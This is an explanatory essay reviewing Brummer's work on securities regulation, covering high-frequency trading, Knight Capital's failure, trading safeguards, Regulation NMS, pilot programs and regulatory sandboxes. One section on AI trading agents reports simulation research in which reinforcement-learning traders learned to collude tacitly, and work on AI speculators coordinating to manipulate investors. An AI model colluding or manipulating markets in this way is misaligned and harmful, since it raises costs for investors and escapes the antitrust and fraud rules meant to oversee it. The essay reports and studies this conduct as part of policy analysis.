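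Later research suggests that the effect of high-frequency trading on liquidity depends on the kind of market stress. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined the most extreme 0.1 percent of ten-second price moves, using Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 in which the exchange had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. When one stock jumped or plunged alone, these firms on balance supplied liquidity by taking the other side of slower traders' orders, but when several stocks moved sharply at once, they demanded more liquidity than they supplied. Because systemic risk concerns simultaneous moves, this is fairly good evidence for Brummer's worry, even though the firms' behavior in the typical extreme move contradicts it.

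In *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020) used Paris trading records from 2013 and found that fast traders consumed liquidity during flash crashes, even when the exchange was rewarding them for supplying it. Slower traders stabilized the market. A contract to make markets therefore may not change fast traders' behavior much during a crash. Since 2018, European law has required firms whose algorithms make markets to sign agreements with trading venues, but it excuses them from making markets in exceptional circumstances.

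In the United States, the exchanges banned stub quotes in December 2010 by requiring market makers to quote within a set distance of the market price. Regulators relied mainly on trading pauses and did not restore a general duty to trade against a falling market. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, falls in the S&P 500 halted the entire stock market on four separate days. Liquidity was poor, but trading resumed each time. In April 2025 the index lost more than 10 percent in two days after new US tariffs, but trading continued without a halt. Neither episode resembled 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes for no economic reason. But investors in 2020 and 2025 were reacting to real news, so these episodes provide little evidence of how today's market would absorb one badly designed order.

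### Knight Capital

For his second route, faulty code, Brummer cites Knight Capital, a large broker-dealer. He says it lost over $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2013 through unexpected and, "according to some", freak algorithm activity. The date is wrong. Knight's loss occurred on August 1, 2012, and 2013 is when the SEC published its findings. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million. (The $440 million was Knight's own early estimate.)

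"Freak" is also misleading, because the SEC's order describes a series of ordinary mistakes:

- Knight was updating the software that sent customers' orders to trading venues. A technician copied the new code to seven of its eight servers and missed the last one, and nobody checked.
- The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.
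- Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they had filled it. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out small orders, millions in total. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this started Power Peg on those too. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some and short about $3.15 billion of others.

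Knight's failure supports Brummer's basic point that a program can do damage faster than people can understand it. It gives less support to his larger claim about systemic risk. Some stocks moved sharply, but the loss fell almost entirely on Knight, which other firms had to rescue within days. Knight was also a registered broker-dealer, already subject to a rule designed to prevent this kind of accident, so the failure did not come from bypassing a gatekeeper.

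### Technical safeguards

That rule was the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Any broker-dealer that sends orders to an exchange, for itself or for customers, must have automatic controls that reject obviously mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm past preset financial limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

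A control can also be too loose. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to British regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order.

Price bands protect the market when a firm's own controls fail. After the flash crash, the exchanges first paused trading in any S&P 500 stock that moved more than 10 percent in five minutes. Since 2013, a system called limit up-limit down has instead barred trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For large stocks, the limit is generally 5 percent above or below that average, so a sale of Accenture at a penny, as in the flash crash, should now be impossible. If trading is stuck at the edge of the band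 for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes.

The bands have also caused problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015, in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings could not do so while trading in the fund or its holdings was stopped. In June 2024, a software fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares trade at $185 instead of more than $600,000. The NYSE canceled the trades.

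Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges, clearinghouses and the larger alternative trading systems to test their systems, keep backups and report failures to the SEC. Brummer mentions the rule as an example of regulation by objectives, but it would not have covered Knight, the broker-dealer in his own example. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend the rule to the largest broker-dealers but dropped the plan in June 2025.

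The flash crash also showed how slowly regulators could reconstruct what had happened. Investors made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m. on May 6, and staff had to combine records that trading venues kept in different forms. In 2012 the SEC therefore ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks every order from placement to execution or cancellation. The exchanges and FINRA began reporting to it in November 2018, and broker-dealers in June 2020. Brokers have fought over who should pay for it, and critics object to the government collecting so much information about investors. A proposal of November 2026 would restructure it. Regulators would find it much harder to learn whether fast traders had withdrawn or a program had misfired without something like the audit trail, although it cannot stop a crash.

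### AI trading agents

The controls on orders also matter for AI trading agents. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent to their account and have it trade shares. Several competitors offer something similar. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Robinhood treats the agents as outside tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and customers accept all the risk of what the agents do.

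On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about these services. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether existing rules can apply at all. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. They urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

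This closely matches the pattern Brummer described. A broker has a suitability duty only when it recommends something. Here the agent chooses the investment, the broker says it recommended nothing, and the agent's developer may not be licensed. The market access rule is less affected, because the orders still pass through a registered broker that has to check them. But those checks can catch only orders that are too large or plainly mistaken, so an unsuitable investment of normal size would pass.

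Agents that learn could also harm markets without any malfunction. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $101, and every 12 shares they buy push the price up by a cent. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises to about $100.67, and each makes about $133. If each buys only 300, the price rises to $100.50 and each makes $150. Either could do better by secretly buying more, so human traders would normally need an agreement to hold back.

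Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would hold back without an agreement to do so. They simulated a market with a few informed traders, some uninformed ones and a market maker who sets the price. Each informed trader was a reinforcement-learning program, which tries different order sizes over many rounds and increasingly chooses those that have earned the most. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate, yet they learned to trade less on their information than competitors would and made higher profits. The market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

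*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways that trading programs came to limit their trading. In some markets, they learned to punish a rival that traded too much, which works only if prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too great. In others, they shared a bias that the survey calls "artificial stupidity", a borrowed phrase. After a large order lost money through bad luck, a program stopped trying large orders and never learned that they were usually profitable. When every program made this mistake, all of them profited from it, even in efficient markets.

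These results come from a very simple market. Real markets have many more traders, and a newcomer could profit from information that the others were leaving unused. The programs also had a long time to adapt to each other in conditions that hardly changed. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, but not that it is happening on any exchange. Dou and Goldstein's newer work, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), looks at a more active form of collusion, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices have risen.

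The Bank of England has become more worried about such agents. Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, raised the problem early in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). He said "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or make volatility worse, and warned that heads of trading would be held responsible (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). But in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The following June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person approve everything an agent does (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

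In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the full committee had also examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. Neither warning described a market failure that AI agents had already caused.

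Brummer foresaw two of Hall's three dangers, volatility and the loss of liquidity. He did not foresee the collusion, or that many agents built on the same model might make the same error together. The collusion is a problem for his view that the rules against fraud adapt easily to new technology. Under American antitrust law, competitors' restraint is generally illegal price-fixing only if they agreed to it, and market manipulation generally requires intent. When two programs each learn to trade less, there is no agreement or deception, and their owners may not know it is happening.

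## Regulatory experiments: Regulation NMS, pilot programs and innovation hubs

### The order protection rule

Brummer's main example of a one-time rule with unforeseen effects is Regulation NMS, the SEC's 2005 package of rules for linking stock-trading venues. He dates it to 2007, when venues had to start complying with its central provision, Rule 611. Known as the order protection rule, it bars a trade at a price worse than the best protected quote on another exchange.

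Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares. The lowest offer on Exchange A is 300 shares at $41.22, and the lowest on Exchange B is 100 shares at $41.20. If the order arrives at A, A can't fill all of it at $41.22. It can find someone willing to match $41.20, send the order to B, or cancel it. The broker can also split the order in advance, sending an order for 100 shares to B and one for 200 to A at the same time. The customer then pays $12,364 instead of $12,366.

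In Brummer's example, a buyer could get Twitter shares for $41.22 on Nasdaq, but the broker has to send him to Archipelago for a "better price" of $42, which is worse for a buyer. Brummer also writes that orders had to go to the venue displaying the best price. But the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains that a venue may keep an order if it matches that price, even if it never displays quotes. This is why dark pools and wholesalers could continue to grow under the rule.

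A venue had to know the best price on every exchange before it traded, and quotes change too many times a second for a person to compare them. The rule also protected only quotes that a computer could fill immediately, so other venues could ignore quotes from a slow floor auction. According to the SEC's 2010 concept release on market structure, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79 percent in January 2005 to 25 percent in October 2009.

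Brummer goes too far when he says the rule "ignited" the electronic networks and even algorithmic trading. Island had opened nine years before the SEC adopted the rule, and the NYSE had already agreed to merge with Archipelago. The rule sped up a change already well under way and made manual trading much harder to keep.

### The proposal to repeal it

Two of the five commissioners voted against Regulation NMS in 2005. One of them, Paul Atkins, now chairs the SEC, which proposed on June 11, 2026, to repeal Rule 611. The proposal would also end a ban on quotes that "lock" or "cross" the market, where one exchange's bid equals or exceeds another's offer.

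Atkins (2026), in *Statement At The SEC Open Meeting On The Trade-Through Rule*, argued that the rule was meant to encourage traders to display their orders, but that trading had increasingly moved elsewhere. He also blamed it for the growing number of venues. Because the best quote on even the smallest exchange counts, brokers in effect have to connect to every exchange and buy its data. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports the SEC's estimate that a broker connected to all 17 pays about $5.7 million a year for this. Ten of the exchanges each handle less than 1 percent of trading. The SEC estimates that repeal would yield $54 million to $77 million a year in benefits.

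The wholesaler Citadel Securities objected that this comes to only about $250,000 per trading day in a huge market. According to Chmiel (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*, the firm warned that brokers would bypass better prices on exchanges more often, giving traders less reason to post good quotes there. It would rather limit protection to exchanges above a minimum trading volume, and a 1 percent cutoff would leave seven protected. Citadel's warning deserves some weight because wholesalers might expect to gain if more orders bypassed the exchanges, though the firm also has an interest in holding new competitors to the old rule.

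Some individual investors sent the SEC a form letter (*Letter Type B*) quoting the acknowledgment in the proposal that wholesalers might give these investors worse prices. The exchange MEMX (2026) feared that repeal alone would reduce the number of displayed orders.

The SEC responds that brokers would still owe customers "best execution", a separate duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available. But SIFMA, the industry's trade body, wants guidance on what that duty would require before the SEC removes the rule. It also doubts the promised savings, since brokers might need every exchange's data to show they had met the duty.

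The comment period closed on August 17. According to Gayed, Jamie Selway, who runs the SEC's trading division, said in October that a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027. The rule remains in force in the meantime.

When the SEC proposed repealing the rule, Commissioner Hester Peirce asked how the staff would measure the effects, in remarks carried by Mondo Visione. A pilot could measure some of them by suspending the rule for randomly chosen stocks, but none of the three alternatives the SEC analyzed is a pilot. A pilot would show whether customers got worse prices, but it would show much less about the savings, because brokers would still have to connect to every exchange to trade the other stocks.

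### Brummer's remedies

Brummer's first alternative to detailed rules is objectives-based regulation. The regulator sets a goal, lets firms choose their methods, and judges them by whether they reach it. His examples include the suitability rule and Regulation SCI.

He admits that this approach works badly when goals conflict or when a new practice only partly resembles an old abuse. He also says it needs a permanent increase in supervisors, and emergency powers for when firms read a goal too loosely. His cautionary example is the duty of best execution. Brokers decided that some customers valued speed and certainty over price, charged more for both, and found more opportunities to profit at customers' expense. He thought that without further guidance the duty was declining "into irrelevance". The SEC is now relying on that duty to replace Rule 611. It proposed its own, more detailed best-execution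 rule in December 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025.

The second remedy is the pilot program, a rule that applies for a limited time so that regulators can measure its effects. Brummer works out an example for crowdfunding portals, which were not allowed to give investment advice. He asks whether letting them say more about the companies they list would help investors or mislead them. The SEC would assign portals at random to three groups:

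- The first could publish simple facts about an entrepreneur, such as a credit score (with consent) or whether he had passed a business course.
- The second could do the same, and could also screen the companies it listed and advertise that it did so.
- The third, the control group, would stay under the existing restrictions.

Portals would report how many campaigns succeeded, how quickly they raised money, how many complaints investors made, and how many ventures failed. After a year the SEC would assess how the experiment had affected investors' decisions, the speed of fundraising and the portals' profits. It could then write a rule, extend the experiment or try a different one.

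The design has some weaknesses. Faster fundraising is good for companies but not necessarily for investors, and many bad startups take longer than a year to fail. Weak companies could move from the portals that screened to those in the control group, which would make screening look more effective than it was. A few portals, such as Wefunder and StartEngine, handle much of the business, so the results could depend heavily on which group each was assigned to. Randomizing offerings instead of portals would give the SEC many more cases to compare.

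The SEC never ran the experiment. It settled part of the question through ordinary rulemaking in October 2015, when it adopted crowdfunding rules that let portals turn companies away and highlight offerings by objective criteria, as long as the portals did not recommend those offerings.

Brummer's third remedy is the innovation hub, a team inside the regulator that advises firms with new products and learns from them. His model is the hub that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2014, which gave each firm it accepted a dedicated contact and up to a year of support after authorization. He would add incentives, including tax credits for firms that improve investor protection. A trading venue that installed speed bumps or an off switch might also get relief from market-making duties.

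The trading venue IEX used a "speed bump" that delayed incoming orders by 350 microseconds to reduce fast traders' advantage. The delay raised doubts about whether IEX's quotes were "immediate" enough for Rule 611 to protect. In June 2016 the SEC, without using an innovation hub, reinterpreted "immediate" to allow very short delays and approved IEX as an exchange.

Brummer would keep fixed rules where change is slow or predictable, and use objectives where innovation is fast but relationships between market participants remain stable. He would reserve pilots, the most expensive option, for cases where the design keeps costs low or where uncertainty and potential harm are greatest. The second condition is awkward because a failed experiment could also hurt investors most in those markets. He calls for "proper safeguards" but does not say what they would be.

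Brummer acknowledges procedural obstacles. The SEC might have to invite public comment once before a pilot and again before a permanent rule, which could double the work. Any new data collection needs approval from the White House office that reviews regulations, and tax incentives would need legislation. The burden has grown since he wrote, because a February 2025 executive order requires the SEC to submit its major rules to that office for general review, from which it had been exempt as an independent agency.

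### What the pilots showed

The SEC had already run one fairly successful experiment, which Brummer mentions only in passing. In 2005 it suspended its price restrictions on short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. It did this for about a thousand stocks, taking every third name from a list ranked by trading volume. Its economists found little harm, and in 2007 the SEC abolished the restrictions for all stocks. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it brought back a narrower version. The pilot had run in calm markets, so it could not show what short sellers would do in a panic.

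Brummer's model for the future was the tick size pilot. The tick is the smallest step between quoted prices, usually one cent. Supporters of a wider tick hoped that dealers would earn more per trade in small companies' stocks and would therefore trade and promote them more. They hoped this might encourage small companies to go public.

The tick size pilot ran from October 2016 to September 2018 and covered companies worth no more than $3 billion whose shares did not trade heavily. Brummer describes a one-year pilot with a $5 billion limit, which was the SEC's 2014 plan. The exchanges and FINRA randomly assigned about 1,200 stocks to three equal groups, all quoted in five-cent steps. Stocks in the first group could still be traded at other prices, while those in the second generally had to be traded in five-cent steps too. The third group also had a "trade-at" rule, which usually stopped dark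 pools and wholesalers from merely matching a price displayed on an exchange. More than a thousand other stocks kept the one-cent tick.

A stock once quoted at $10.00 bid and $10.01 offered could now be quoted no more tightly than $10.00 and $10.05. An investor who bought 100 shares and immediately resold them lost $5 instead of $1. In *US Tick Size Pilot*, the economists Barbara Rindi and Ingrid Werner found that spreads widened and more shares were waiting at the best prices. Small orders became more expensive, and market makers earned more. The higher costs were concentrated in stocks whose spreads had been under five cents. The extra depth may have helped some large investors, but part of it came from orders that were once spread over several prices and now had to share one.

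Rui Albuquerque, Shiyun Song and Chen Yao (2020) found in *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks* that the wider tick lowered the prices of affected stocks, and they estimated the loss to investors at roughly $7 billion. This was a paper loss on shares investors owned, in addition to their trading costs. The SEC let the pilot expire.

The wider tick failed, but the experiment did what Brummer wanted. Random assignment made it hard to blame the results on market conditions, and the SEC avoided making a costly mistake permanent. Nobody could study Rule 611 this way, because it came to apply to every listed stock.

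But the pilot did not make regulation quick. The SEC drew on its results in 2024 when it moved in the opposite direction. According to MEMX's *Road to Implementation* (2025), the new rule cuts the tick to half a cent for stocks with an average spread of 1.5 cents or less. The SEC has since postponed compliance until November 2027 and ordered a review of the rule, according to a statement carried by Mondo Visione (2026). If the tick changes at all, the first change will come nine years after the pilot ended.

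### The Transaction Fee Pilot in court

In December 2018 the SEC adopted a one-to-two-year pilot to test whether exchanges' fees and rebates distorted brokers' choice of exchange. It would have lowered the cap on fees to one-tenth of a cent per share for 730 stocks, banned rebates for another 730, and left the rest under the old rules. The NYSE, Nasdaq and Cboe, whose revenue was at stake, sued before the limits took effect.

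In *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC* (2020), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the pilot. The Exchange Act lets the SEC make rules necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act, and requires it to consider their effects on competition and efficiency. The SEC had said that it did not know whether the existing fees were harmful or how the pilot would affect the market, and wanted the data to find out. The court held that Congress had not authorized a "one-off" rule that put heavy and unequal burdens on firms merely to learn whether there was a problem to regulate.

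The decision does not outlaw pilots. The short-selling pilot lifted a restriction, and the exchanges and FINRA filed the tick size plan themselves, though on the SEC's orders. Brummer's crowdfunding experiment would also mostly loosen the rules, and the SEC has broad power to grant exemptions. The ruling matters most when the SEC wants to impose new costs on unwilling firms and cannot yet say what is wrong, which is close to the situation in which Brummer thinks pilots are most useful. The SEC would be on safer legal ground if it identified a problem and proposed a solution before running a pilot to test it.

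In 2024, the SEC adopted for all stocks the lower fee cap it had earlier wanted to test on 730 of them. This time the D.C. Circuit upheld it, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds SEC Tick Size/Fee-Cap Rule, but Its Future Remains Uncertain* (2025). The court decided the two cases on different records, but together they give the SEC a reason to regulate everyone permanently even when it would learn more from a temporary test on some stocks.

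### Innovation hubs and sandboxes

American regulators copied the British hub within a few years. The CFTC opened LabCFTC in 2017, and the SEC opened FinHub in 2018. Daniel Gorfine, who led LabCFTC when it opened, had written about crowdfunding with Brummer, and Brummer thanks him in the article.

Britain's FCA had by then gone further, opening a regulatory sandbox in 2016 in which firms try out a product on a limited number of real customers under agreed safeguards. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving toward a wider launch. That figure is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, since the FCA had chosen firms it considered promising and had no comparison group.

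Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 percent and its chance of raising any by about half. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The comparison is still weaker than a randomized one, because the FCA picked the firms. The study also does not show whether the firms' customers got better or safer products.

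Critics say that such schemes favor industry. A regulator that is supposed to help firms succeed may become reluctant to punish them, and investors may mistake admission for official approval. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, said in 2018, "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." The extra capital that Cornelli and colleagues measured is consistent with both this objection and the case for sandboxes, because investors may have learned something true about the firms or may have relied on the FCA's reputation.

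Defenders reply that new firms will launch anyway, and that a regulator does better to watch them early, while they have few customers. Firms in the FCA's sandbox also still needed authorization. These arguments are reasonable for a scheme with strict limits and published results, but less convincing for tax credits or lighter regulatory duties, which reward a firm before anyone knows whether its safeguards work.

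The SEC's plans for an "innovation exemption" raise the same problem. Atkins said in July 2025 that it would let firms quickly offer services that did not fit existing rules, including ones based on tokenized securities. Possible conditions included regular reports to the SEC and limits on who could trade. As he described it, the exemption had no control group, so the SEC would see what happened at exempt firms without knowing how their customers would have fared under the ordinary rules. According to Chmiel, Citadel Securities has warned that venues for tokenized shares could ignore better prices in the conventional market.

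### Brummer's later views

The "innovation trilemma" that Brummer and Yesha Yadav set out in 2019 describes the difficulty more clearly than the 2015 article does. If regulators want clear rules and market integrity, they will probably ban too much and lose useful innovation. If they want clear rules and innovation, the rules have to be simple and light, which puts market integrity at risk. If they want innovation and market integrity, they need complex conditions and exemptions that firms struggle to follow.

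Pilots and sandboxes mostly belong in the last group. They protect customers while allowing new products, but firms can't be sure what the rules will be when the trial ends. In 2015 Brummer presented experiments mainly as a way to learn more before writing a rule. The trilemma implies that even a well-designed experiment leaves firms with this uncertainty. The trilemma is useful for classifying choices but hard to test, because it sets no threshold for how much clarity or integrity is enough.

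Brummer has been more consistent about regulators using technology themselves. In 2015 he wanted them to build algorithms to detect online fraud, and to measure activity in dark pools and the Rule 144A market continuously. His proposals on AI in that article are limited to such tools. In *Disclosure, Dapps and DeFi* (2022), he argued that disclosure rules designed for traditional companies suit decentralized finance poorly, and looked for ways to adapt them to its technology. His compliance company, Bluprynt, could profit if regulators came to rely on automated disclosure.
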